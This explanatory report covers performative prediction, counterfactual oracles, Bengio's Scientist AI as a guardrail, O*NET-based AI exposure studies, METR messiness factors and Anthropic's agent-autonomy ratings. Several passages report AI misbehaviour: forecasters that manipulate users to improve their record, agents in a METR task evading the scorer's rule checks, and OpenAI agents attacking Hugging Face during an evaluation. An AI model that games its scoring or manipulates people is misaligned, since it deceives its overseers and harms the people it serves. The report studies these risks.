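When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the lowest average error can differ from the true probability. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias shifts with the prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of heads is 0.70 plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.50. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. A forecast of about 83 per cent raises the true chance to only about 77 per cent, but its average error is lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable.

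Developers usually retrain on whatever happened last time, as the regulator did, rather than search for the optimal model in this way. Retraining tends towards stable points. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it reaches one quickly if the loss function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. The bank example breaks the last condition, because going from 19 to 20 per cent sets off a panic.

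A model at a stable point may still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that seek stable points converge on the model with the highest possible error on its own data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, lists newer methods that slow down retraining or protect under-represented groups, but these are still designed to reach stable points.

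Checking the track record doesn't help much either, since the regulator's 99 per cent would pass any such check. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from what happens.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that a question-answering system might also improve its record by manipulating its users into asking easy and useless questions, or by simplifying the world to make it easier to predict.

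### Rewarding the answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove the incentive to make forecasts come true. Their "counterfactual oracle" earns reward only when nobody reads its answer:

1. The oracle writes an answer to a question, such as whether a particular bank will suffer a run.
2. A random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone.
3. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic grader waits for the event and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
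4. If people see the answer, the oracle gets the same fixed reward whatever it wrote.

The oracle therefore scores best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden. Causing a panic can't raise its score, because depositors can react to its answer only on occasions that aren't scored. This makes the forecast an output task again, like predicting the weather.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Suppose a shaky bank has a 30 per cent chance of a run if nobody hears a forecast. The oracle reports 30 per cent, but if the regulator publishes this, the chance rises to 99 per cent. The regulator can still make good use of the forecast by keeping it private and lending the bank money, but it can't treat the forecast as a prediction of what will happen after it acts.

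Feedback is also scarce. If the device hides 1 per cent of answers, a thousand questions give about ten scored forecasts. Hiding half of them gives five hundred, but users then lose half the oracle's answers.

The scheme doesn't work for some artifacts. A business plan can't be scored by its profit when the answer is hidden, because nobody reads the plan or carries it out. One workaround is to ask the oracle to predict the plan that a team of consultants would write, and to hire the consultants whenever the device hides the answer. That costs money, and the oracle then aims only for a plan the consultants could have written. Like the boxed agent, the oracle must also maximize its score on one question at a time. If publishing an answer today could make tomorrow's hidden question easier, the incentive to steer people would return.

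### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a more general predictor in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without having goals of its own. One part, the world model, proposes theories that could account for the available data. Another part answers questions about how probable a statement is, by averaging over those theories:

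P(statement | data) = the sum, over all theories, of P(statement | theory) × P(theory | data)

Given the data and some starting assumptions, this calculation has one correct value, regardless of what anyone wants. Training should push the system towards that value, so it would have no incentive to slant an answer to get a reaction. The design also treats a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and the sentence itself may be true or false. An ordinary language model learns to imitate such sentences, and Bengio and colleagues worry that it picks up human aims in the process.

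One proposed use is to check the actions of a separate AI agent. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm under a theory with a probability of 0.9, and a 40 per cent chance under a rival theory with a probability of 0.1. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049, or about 5 per cent, so a guardrail set at 1 per cent blocks the action. Most of that estimate comes from the theory that is probably false, so it matters that the system keeps more than one theory.

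The evidence behind the proposal is mostly theoretical. The 2025 paper is a research plan and describes no working Scientist AI. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to pursue the plan. Bengio and other colleagues had earlier tested a related guardrail on a small simulated gambling problem in which bad choices cause an "explosion". That was a reasonable test of the mathematics, but it provides little evidence about whether a large network trained to predict would stay free of goals.

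Yudkowsky's switch is an obvious objection. Anyone can ask a Scientist AI which of a thousand actions would most likely make a firm profitable, carry out the top answer, and repeat. This loop is an agent, even if the predictor inside it has no goals. Bengio's guardrail uses the same predictor to evaluate such agents' actions, but someone has to install it and act on the results.

A trained network also only approximates the correct probabilities. The network might have goals even though the formula it approximates has none, and its errors could then be biased in a particular direction. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the answers closer to the correct ones, which is plausible but far from demonstrated.

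Performative questions are a problem even for a perfect predictor. "This bank will suffer a run" has no single probability until the people asking specify whether the answer will be published, which the counterfactual oracle's design does for them. But if the answer will be public, 5 and 99 per cent are both correct in the regulator's case, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the harmless answer.

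### Artifacts that have to anticipate their readers

A proof can be excellent even if its maker has no model of how people will use it. The same is true of a molecule that binds a protein, a program that meets a fixed specification, or a weather forecast. A bridge designer needs a detailed model of the bridge but only a rough one of the drivers.

Persuasive text is different because it is good to the extent that it persuades readers. A system can write a decent fundraising letter by imitating letters that worked, because the people who wrote them already thought about how donors would react. To write a better letter than those, or to persuade a particular donor, the system has to predict how readers will react.

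Strategies vary more in whether the writer has to predict how readers will react. Someone writing a secret plan for a price war has to predict what rivals will do when prices fall, but not how they would react to reading the plan. If the plan has to persuade a sceptical board, the writer also has to predict how the board will react to it.

Policymakers usually need to anticipate how people will respond to a policy once they learn about it. People adapt to rules, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction. For example, if a university rewards applicants for volunteering, more applicants will volunteer, including people who have no interest in it. Some policies work almost entirely because people believe them. A government that promises to cover every deposit can stop a bank run without paying out anything if depositors trust the promise, and nobody can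 draft such a promise well without predicting whether they will.

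## What occupational databases say about artifact-producing work

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, is a natural starting point for measuring how much ordinary paid work ends in an artifact. Economists have used it for several well-known estimates of AI's effect on jobs.

### What an O*NET record contains

O*NET describes a job as a list of short task statements, such as "Draw sketches to illustrate specified materials or assembly sequence." Release 31.0 has 18,838 of them, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*, and each belongs to exactly one occupation. O*NET's *Task Ratings* adds ratings on three scales for 911 occupations:

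- Importance is how much the task matters to the job.
- Relevance is the percentage of workers who say the task is part of their job.
- Frequency is how often they do it, in seven steps that run from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".

A task counts as "core" if its relevance is at least 67 per cent and its average importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale. All other tasks are "supplemental".

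The Voorhees Center's *Technical Writers* reproduces 2022 ratings for the tasks of technical writers, who produce things like equipment manuals. Completing a writing assignment according to set standards scores 94 out of 100 for importance, and writers do it hourly or more often. Editing other people's material scores 81, and they do it more than once a week.

A record also gives the date of the data and the number of workers who answered. But it has no field for how to judge whether a worker did the task well, so anyone sorting the statements into output and outcome tasks has to infer that from the wording.

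### Technical writers and sales managers

The first section's test is whether the score would be the same if nobody acted on the artifact. It applies to all fifteen tasks in O*NET's *Technical Writers* and to the seventeen O*NET tasks for sales managers listed in Peirce College's *Career Details*. The college's wording is a little old, but O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* has eight of the same tasks in nearly identical words.

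| Occupation | Task statement, in full or in part | Kind of task | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writer | "Develop or maintain online help documentation" | Output | An editor can judge the pages before anyone uses them |
| Technical writer | "Select photographs, drawings, sketches, diagrams, and charts" | Output | The selection is part of the finished document |
| Technical writer | "Arrange for typing, duplication, and distribution of material" | Outcome | Copies have to reach people |
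| Technical writer | "Observe production, developmental, and experimental activities" | Unclear | The writer learns something but hands nothing over |
| Sales manager | "Review operational records and reports to project sales" | Output | The projection is a forecast |
| Sales manager | "Resolve customer complaints regarding sales and service" | Outcome | The customer has to be satisfied |
| Sales manager | "Oversee regional and local sales managers and their staffs" | Outcome | Success depends on what other people do |
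| Sales manager | "Determine price schedules and discount rates" | Unclear | A price list is an artifact, but the firm may judge it by profit |

Sorting the remaining statements in the same way gives these totals:

| Occupation | Output | Unclear | Outcome | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | 9 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Sales managers | 3 | 4 | 10 | 17 |

The writers' four unclear tasks all involve gathering information, such as interviewing engineers or reading trade catalogues. Their second task, conferring with customers and executives to settle what a document should cover, is an outcome task because the others have to agree. The sales managers' other two output tasks are assessing the potential of store locations and working out what customers prefer. Their unclear tasks are setting prices, planning advertising, preparing budgets and advising customers on equipment.

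Someone else could reasonably classify several of these tasks differently. For example, a sales projection is no longer an ordinary forecast if the firm makes it a target. But the contrast between the two jobs is fairly robust. Depending on how one classifies the unclear cases, output tasks make up 60 to 87 per cent of the writers' list and 18 to 41 per cent of the sales managers'.

These are percentages of statements, which could differ greatly from percentages of working time. O*NET's frequency scale records how often people do a task but not how long it takes. Counting statements equally can also give odd results. When researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere used O*NET to estimate how much language models could speed up each occupation, barbers scored fairly high, which the researchers attributed to ignoring how important each task is to the job.

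### "Prepare a report" and "increase sales"

Some task statements in O*NET are quick to classify because they name only an artifact or only a result. The list for sales engineers, who sell technical equipment, includes both an artifact ("generate reports") and a result ("Secure and renew orders and arrange delivery").

Other statements combine an output with an outcome. According to O*NET's *How do they match*, advertising managers "plan and prepare advertising and promotional material to increase sales". This statement could describe either kind of task. Preparing a brochure is an output task if the manager's boss approves it based on its text and pictures, in which case "to increase sales" just explains why the firm wants a brochure. It is an outcome task if the boss waits for the quarter's sales figures before judging it.

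Even a task statement that names only an artifact can leave open how the work is judged. Suppose a technical writer produces a repair manual for a washing machine. An editor could check it against the machine and the company's style guide, or the company could count how many customers still phone for help. The writer would produce "online help documentation" either way, but a writer judged by the number of calls has a reason to hide the helpline number on the last page.

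O*NET also groups tasks from different jobs into broader "detailed work activities", which makes the problem worse. One activity, executing sales or other financial transactions, covers both casino cashiers who cash cheques for gamblers and online merchants who email customers to confirm that an order has shipped. The merchant's task produces an artifact, the email, but the cashier has to hand over money.

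### How exposure studies rate the same statements

Labour economists have mostly used these statements to measure exposure, the degree to which AI could perform or speed up a job's tasks. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote the rubric that later work has leaned on most. A rater reads a task statement or a detailed work activity and decides whether a large language model could at least halve the time a person needs, without lowering the quality:

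- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot such as ChatGPT could halve the time on its own.
- E2, exposure with extra software: a chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of a language model could. This includes image generation.

Eloundou and colleagues then calculate three scores for an occupation. The lowest, α, is the share of tasks rated E1. The highest, ζ, is the share rated either E1 or E2. The middle score, β, counts each E2 task as half, because somebody still has to build the software. If a job has ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1 and four are E2, then

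α = 0.3, β = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, ζ = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7

The researchers and people who had reviewed model answers for OpenAI rated the tasks, as did an early version of GPT-4. The humans put 15 per cent of all tasks in E1 and 47 per cent in E1 or E2, while the figures for GPT-4 were 14 and 56 per cent. By the middle score, about 80 per cent of US workers were in jobs where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19 per cent were in jobs where at least half were.

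These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the raters had the chatbots of early 2023 in mind, but the scores are still in use. In August 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) used them to sort more than 730 occupations into five groups and compare employment in each. Since ChatGPT's release, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the Stanford sample has fallen by 3.8 per cent a year in the more exposed occupations and risen by 2.0 per cent a year in the least exposed. Across workers of all ages the differences are modest, and researchers disagree about how much of the pattern is due to AI.

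### What exposure does not measure

A high exposure score does not show that a job consists of output tasks. In the human ratings, writers and authors had a β score of 82.5 per cent and public relations specialists 80.6 per cent. A publisher can judge a manuscript by reading it, but a client who hires a public relations firm mostly cares what the public thinks afterwards. The jobs where the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports substantial declines for young workers are also mixed. They include software development, which produces artifacts, and customer service, which requires solving the customer's problem.

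Resolving a customer complaint is an outcome task, because the complaint is resolved only when the customer accepts the answer. A language model could still easily halve the time an employee spends on it by drafting a polite reply and looking up the refund policy. Singulariki's *Resolve customer complaints or problems*, a page on an unofficial site that combines O*NET with the 2023 ratings, reports that 22 of 25 rated tasks of this kind across different jobs are exposed. Singulariki's *Resolve customer complaints regarding sales and service* gives the sales managers' version a rating of E2. If the site has copied the ratings correctly, a task can be clearly exposed even when it is clearly an outcome task.

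An output task can also be rated E0, the rubric's label for no exposure. Searching for a new mathematical proof is one example, because a model that is bad at the task saves no time. The rating changes as models improve, but finding a proof remains an output task.

The two ideas overlap somewhat. Eloundou and colleagues checked their labels and found that a 50 per cent saving corresponded closely to cases where the AI could do the core of the task or nearly all of it. Their test for equal quality is also close to grading the output: a third party, usually the person who receives it, would not notice or care that a model had helped. But raters applied this test to every statement, including ones like overseeing staff, which don't produce a single artifact for someone to receive. For such tasks, a good rating may mean only that AI could write the emails and schedules that go with the job.

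None of these exposure studies counts the share of tasks that end in a digital artifact. The nearest figure is a cut-off in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on professional work. *GDPval* used a language model to label O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital, and treated an occupation as digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks were, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The cut-off is a rule for choosing occupations and does not measure how much of the economy's work is digital. It would also overstate the share of artifact tasks within the chosen occupations, because digital work includes tasks such as negotiating a contract by email, where success depends on the other side signing.

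### Later indices

Researchers have since changed who does the rating and what counts as exposure. The International Labour Organization's 2025 index, *Generative AI and Jobs*, scores tasks from 0 to 1 on how far generative AI could automate them. It draws on a survey of workers as well as experts and language models. Including workers addresses a weakness of the 2023 study, whose raters mostly had no experience of the jobs they were rating. By this index, about one worker in four worldwide has a job with some exposure.

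Anthropic's 2026 measure of "observed exposure" combines what models could do in theory with records of what people use Claude for. A task counts for more if people use Claude for it at work, and for still more if they delegate the whole task. This comes closer than theoretical capability alone to showing that AI can complete a task. But the measure doesn't record whether users judge the task by its output or its outcome. A user who delegates a sales email, for example, may care about the wording or about the sale.

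The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has combined a similar record of Claude use with its payroll data. Among early-career workers, it found that employment has fallen or grown more slowly in occupations where people mostly delegate whole tasks, but it found no clear pattern in occupations where people mostly work with the AI on tasks. The distinction between delegating and collaborating therefore probably captures something that exposure alone misses, although a correlation across occupations can't show that delegation caused the decline. The lab adds that its exposure measures don't account for demand. If AI makes manuals cheaper, for instance, firms may order more of them.

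### Tasks that are easy or hard to learn

The economist Daron Acemoglu pays more attention to how people can tell whether a task succeeded. In his 2024 working paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a task is easy to learn if success can be observed reliably and the link between the worker's actions and the result is fairly simple, as with boiling an egg. A task is hard to learn if the right action depends on many details of the situation and there is no clear measure of success, as with finding the cause of a persistent cough. Acemoglu expects smaller gains from AI on hard tasks because it has little to learn from except the behaviour of human experts.

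Acemoglu first uses exposure ratings and early experiments to estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Most of those experiments involved easy tasks, and allowing for hard tasks lowers the estimate to less than 0.53 per cent, or roughly 0.05 per cent a year.

National statistics can't yet test an estimate as small as Acemoglu's. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's 2026 update found no break in US productivity growth, which fits his estimate but would also fit one several times larger. His estimate also depends heavily on what AI could do in 2023, the date of the exposure ratings and some of the experiments, so the reasoning about observable success is likely to remain valid longer than the number.

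Some outcome tasks are easy to learn, and some output tasks are hard. Getting people to click on an advertisement is an outcome task, but a computer can record success within seconds. The thirty-year forecast from the first section is an output task that is hard to learn. If Acemoglu is right about learning, the outcome tasks that AI masters first will be those with fast, measurable results, which are also the easiest to train on with ordinary reinforcement learning.

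### How far to trust the ratings

At first sight the human raters and GPT-4 agreed well, giving the same answer on whether a task was E1 for 80.8 per cent of tasks. But both considered E1 rare. If humans had handed out their 15 per cent and GPT-4 its 14 per cent at random, they would still have agreed on

0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86 = 0.75

or about 75 per cent of tasks, mostly ones that neither put in E1. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22.

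People and GPT-4 did much better on the broader question of whether a task was exposed at all, counting E2 as well. They agreed on 82.1 per cent of tasks, compared with about 50 per cent by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. It seems they could tell roughly which tasks AI might help with, but not which ones a chatbot could speed up without extra software.

Even this agreement is partly the result of Eloundou and colleagues adjusting GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels. Rewording the instructions also changed GPT-4's answers, and E1 ratings from two versions of the prompt correlated at 0.61 for the same statements. Averaging by occupation reduces some of this noise but not all of it. GPT-4 rated every task of a mathematician as E1, while human raters gave mathematicians an α score of at most 66.7 per cent.

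Eloundou and colleagues did not study the disagreements rigorously, but they found that humans and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before AI could help, and decisions and counselling, where a rule or custom calls for human judgement. Many of these are outcome tasks. The raters had to imagine how other people would respond, and a one-line statement contains little information about that. Anyone sorting statements into output and outcome tasks faces the same difficulty.

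The task statements also go out of date. A 2021 copy of O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* describes a release that updated 100 occupations. At that rate, updating all 911 occupations that now have task ratings would take about nine releases. The current list for technical writers still includes arranging for typing, and none of its fifteen statements mentions checking a draft that an AI system wrote. Since AI is changing this kind of work quickly, the database is probably least accurate for the jobs AI affects most.

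Some work doesn't appear in any task statement. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a list of tasks may leave out skills that a job quietly requires, and that one task often depends on another being done first. They write that their analysis would be largely invalid if most work can't be split into separate tasks. O*NET's survey of technical writers suggests what is missing. Two-thirds of them have face-to-face discussions every day, and three-quarters call working with a group extremely important, but only two of their fifteen task statements are about talking to anyone. A writer may spend much of the week persuading engineers to answer questions, but the task statements mostly describe work on the manual.

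## Scales for rating how much a task depends on the wider world

World coupling is the degree to which a task's success depends on people, events and systems outside the task's own materials. Two jobs can differ in world coupling even if the same task statement could describe both. An AI agent that breaks something while fixing a bug in a private copy of a program can start again, but an agent making the same repair on a shop's live website may permanently lose orders. People who design tests for AI agents can rate world coupling more precisely than labour economists can, because they have the full instructions and know how the scoring works.

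### METR's messiness factors

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, is best known for measuring how long a task they can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs. Its researchers suspected that their test tasks were tidier than real work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, therefore drew up 16 "messiness" factors, which a rater marks as present or absent. Nine of them bear on world coupling:

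- Real-life source: the task represents a real piece of work that nobody has cut down to an easier part.
- Limited resource: success depends on something that runs out and is hard to replace, such as a fixed number of guesses.
- Hard to reset: the agent can't easily return to the starting position.
- Irreversible mistakes: a fairly weak practitioner would have a more than 20 per cent chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of the work.
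- Changing environment: things that matter to success change even if the agent does nothing.
- Unclear causes: the agent can't easily tell whether its own actions produced a result.
- Opponents: other agents or programs exploit weak moves.
- Real-time coordination: the agent has to work with others as events unfold, or manage several processes at once.
- Scoring that is not fully automatic.

The other seven are mostly about how vague or unfamiliar the task is, for example whether the agent can easily check its answer before submitting it.

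Two contractors and a researcher counted how many of the 16 factors were present in each of METR's longer tasks, which covered software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, so a task with six factors would have a success rate about 32 points below that of an equally long task with two. This rough linear estimate can't hold for much messier work, because going from 3.2 factors to 15 would lower the success rate by 96 points, and most tasks had success rates below 96% to begin with.

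The estimate also provides little evidence about scoring and opponents, which are among the factors that matter most here. Both factors varied little, because a program scored every task and none involved dealing with other autonomous agents. The suite has kept this form as it has grown. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), each task consists of instructions, a field for the answer and a program that scores it, which makes most of them output tasks. METR's ratings therefore mainly compare tidy output tasks with messy ones.

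The success rates come from models released by early 2025 and are now out of date. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half, so METR found no sign that progress had stalled on messy work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half, and argues that METR could well have made this its main result. That is a reasonable complaint about how people read the 2025 study, but the figure is a poor guide to current agents. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that its tasks are becoming too easy for it to measure the best agents well. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion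 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still cites the 2025 finding on messiness and calls the test tasks "cleaner" than real paid work.

### Anthropic's ratings of agent actions

Another approach is to rate the actions agents take in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic drew them at random from its customers' traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Its model, Claude, read each call in context and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means nothing bad follows if the action goes wrong, and a 10 means it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently.

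Anthropic then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

About 80 per cent of the calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to have some human involvement. The 73 per cent is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

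Only 0.8 per cent of the actions looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That is a share of actions, though, and the share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be far higher. If every call had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a job of 100 calls would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55 per cent. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, which would make the true share lower. Anthropic could not check, because it had no reliable way to link its customers' separate calls into whole jobs.

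### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions

An agent's access to the world matters as well as its task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- autonomy, or how far the agent can act without outside direction;
- efficacy, or how much it can perceive and affect its environment;
- goal complexity, which rises when the agent has to break a goal into many subgoals and balance them;
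- generality, or the range of tasks it can do.

Efficacy is the closest to world coupling. It combines the agent's degree of control with the kind of environment it works in. In a "mediated" environment, the agent affects the world only through people who interpret its output or act on it.

| Degree of control | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
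| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The matrix can't separate output tasks from outcome tasks, because an agent that can only hand over an artifact works in a mediated environment, and so does the business advisor from the first section, which has an outcome task. The matrix is more useful for showing how tools affect efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the chat-only ChatGPT-3.5 an efficacy of 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control a 3, and a Waymo self-driving car a 4. Giving a model a browser can therefore raise its efficacy even if its task stays the same.

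### A theory of tasks

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues wanted AI researchers to be able to change one feature of a task's surroundings and measure the effect, as aircraft engineers do when they raise the wind speed in a simulation. They describe a world by its variables, the laws that change them, their starting values, the values they may take and any relations between them that always hold. A task gives an agent some states to reach and others to avoid. The agent's body consists of the variables it can read and those it can set.

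In one example, a car has to travel 8 units of distance over a frictionless surface with 10 units of fuel. At full power, it burns all its fuel in the first second, coasts the rest of the way and arrives after 2.863 seconds. At 0.15 units of fuel per second, it takes 9.865 seconds and has 8.52 units left. Researchers can add friction, wind, hills or a delay in the sensors and know exactly what they have changed. Friction, for instance, would slow the car once its fuel ran out, so starting at full power might no longer work.

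The three-case definition from the first section carries over to this scheme. A proof task's goal involves only the variables that hold the proof, a forecasting task's goal also involves variables the agent can't influence, and a shop-running task's goal depends on variables the agent can influence but not set directly, such as the bank balance.

Thórisson and colleagues wrote that no such theory existed yet, and that describing even dishwashing would take many variables and laws. The designers of a recent test called HORIZON pursue part of the idea. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need, and the designers then lengthen tasks in controlled steps. By this definition, a simple task doesn't count as long just because a clumsy agent makes 50 attempts at it. But the intrinsic horizon measures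 length, and a long task such as a proof may not depend on the outside world at all.

### A proof, a forecast and a shop

The table below, this report's own illustration, scores three tasks on six of METR's factors, giving 1 if a factor is present and 0 if it is absent. The first task is to prove a given theorem in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The second is to forecast a firm's sales for the coming quarter, when nobody will use the forecast as a target. The third is to run a shop for a year, with success judged by its final bank balance.

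| Factor | Lean proof | Quarterly sales forecast | Running a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited resource | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Irreversible mistakes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Changing environment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear causes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Opponents | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scoring not automatic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The totals put the tasks in a sensible order, but the scoring factor contributes nothing to that order because it measures how hard a task is to grade, not whether success depends on the world. A program can read a bank balance as easily as it can check a proof, whereas a short story, which is an output task, usually needs a human judge.

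The forecast gets its point because sales keep changing, but it is still an output task because the forecast doesn't change them. None of the six factors measures whether the agent's work can change what it is scored on. Leaving aside attempts to influence the grader, it can in the shop task but not in the proof or forecast tasks.

### Agreement between raters

Kwa and colleagues don't report how often their three raters agreed on messiness. They did compare graders on a related task, judging whether changes to METR's own code were good enough to use. Scores from different contractors correlated at 50 to 60 per cent, compared with 88 to 91 per cent for people who maintained the code. Familiarity with the work probably helps in rating messiness too, since a rater has to guess how likely a weak practitioner is to make a mistake that can't be undone.

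As with the exposure ratings, raw agreement would overstate how consistent the raters were. They marked a factor as present only about 20 per cent of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would still agree on 68 per cent of their answers.

The other scales leave a lot to the rater's judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Go program AlphaGo an efficacy of 1, because the rules of the game constrain it, but they also say it has complete mastery within the game. A rater who gave more weight to that mastery could reasonably choose 3. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for its ten levels and says the scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting any one of them. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues instead score the code that runs an agent on the impact it allows and the oversight it includes. Raters may find it easier to be consistent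 with this method, because they can all inspect the same code.

### Overlapping factors and misleading totals

METR's factors are not independent. For example, a task that gives the agent only three guesses has a limited resource, is hard to reset and may allow irreversible mistakes, so one rule can add three points to its messiness score. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, although the estimate of 8.1 points per factor controls for length.

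Autonomy is easier to separate from the rest. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent even when its capabilities and surroundings are fixed. Anthropic's averages fit this, since agents handling sodium had higher average risk and lower average autonomy than agents trading cryptocurrency.

A factor can also affect people and agents in opposite ways. METR took a task of finding a fact in a set of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and stopped telling the solver which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34 to 50 per cent. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. The vaguer instructions made it search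 more widely. This result comes from only one task and an old model, but it is a good reason not to assume that every point of messiness makes a task harder for an agent.

Adding up the factor scores can hide the only factor that matters. Permanently deleting a firm's old customer records might score 1 across the six factors, for irreversible mistakes, the same total as the sales forecast. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of an agent that took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two changed anything in the outside world, but one renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Someone deciding how closely to supervise an agent should therefore consider irreversible actions separately, however low the total is.

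### Low scores and staying within the task

A low messiness score is weak evidence that an agent will stay within its task. In one of METR's machine-learning tasks, agents had to build a text-prediction model without using certain operations, such as division. Some agents used forbidden methods indirectly, in ways that the scoring program could not detect. Kwa and colleagues say this did not meaningfully affect their results, and the agents did not have to leave the test environment. But it shows that an agent can break the rules of a self-contained, automatically graded task. OpenAI's agents went much further when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

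Messiness ratings describe what a task requires, and an agent may be able to do much more. The Lean proof scores 0 whether the agent has only the proof checker or also has a web browser and a company credit card. Only an agent with the browser and card can rent the extra computers that were worth up to 0.3 to the proof-seeking agent in the earlier example.

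## What usage records and prices show people want from AI systems

Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a job application mostly wants to get the job. AI companies' records of conversations show the request much more clearly than the goal behind it. Since 2025, several companies have published studies of what their users ask for.

### Asking, doing and expressing

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) samples one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The sample covers only ChatGPT's consumer plans and excludes users who gave their age as under 18 or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. To protect privacy, no researcher read the messages. A language model classified them, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers compared its classifications with human ones on a public set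 of conversations.

One scheme sorts ChatGPT messages by what the user hopes to get. In "asking" messages, the user seeks information or advice. In "doing" messages, the user requests output created mainly by ChatGPT. In "expressing" messages, the user does neither.

| Class | Example | All messages | Work messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | "How do I create a budget for this quarter?" | 49% | 35% |
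| Doing | "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" | 40% | 56% |
| Expressing | A greeting or a remark about one's feelings | 11% | 9% |

"Doing" mostly means producing an artifact rather than acting on the world. All five examples of doing messages in the model's instructions ask for text or code: a rewritten email, a report, a project timeline, a table of names and dates, and set-up files for a program. Doing messages about writing alone made up nearly 35 per cent of work messages. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they supplied.

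Many asking messages are also requests for an artifact, since an answer is a finished text. In an example from Chatterji and colleagues, a user might ask how to recover from a sports injury (asking) or request a recovery plan to print out (doing). In both cases, ChatGPT supplies a text and the user wants to recover. The message doesn't show whether the user will judge the text by reading it or by how the injury feels in a month, so the three classes can't be used to count outcome tasks.

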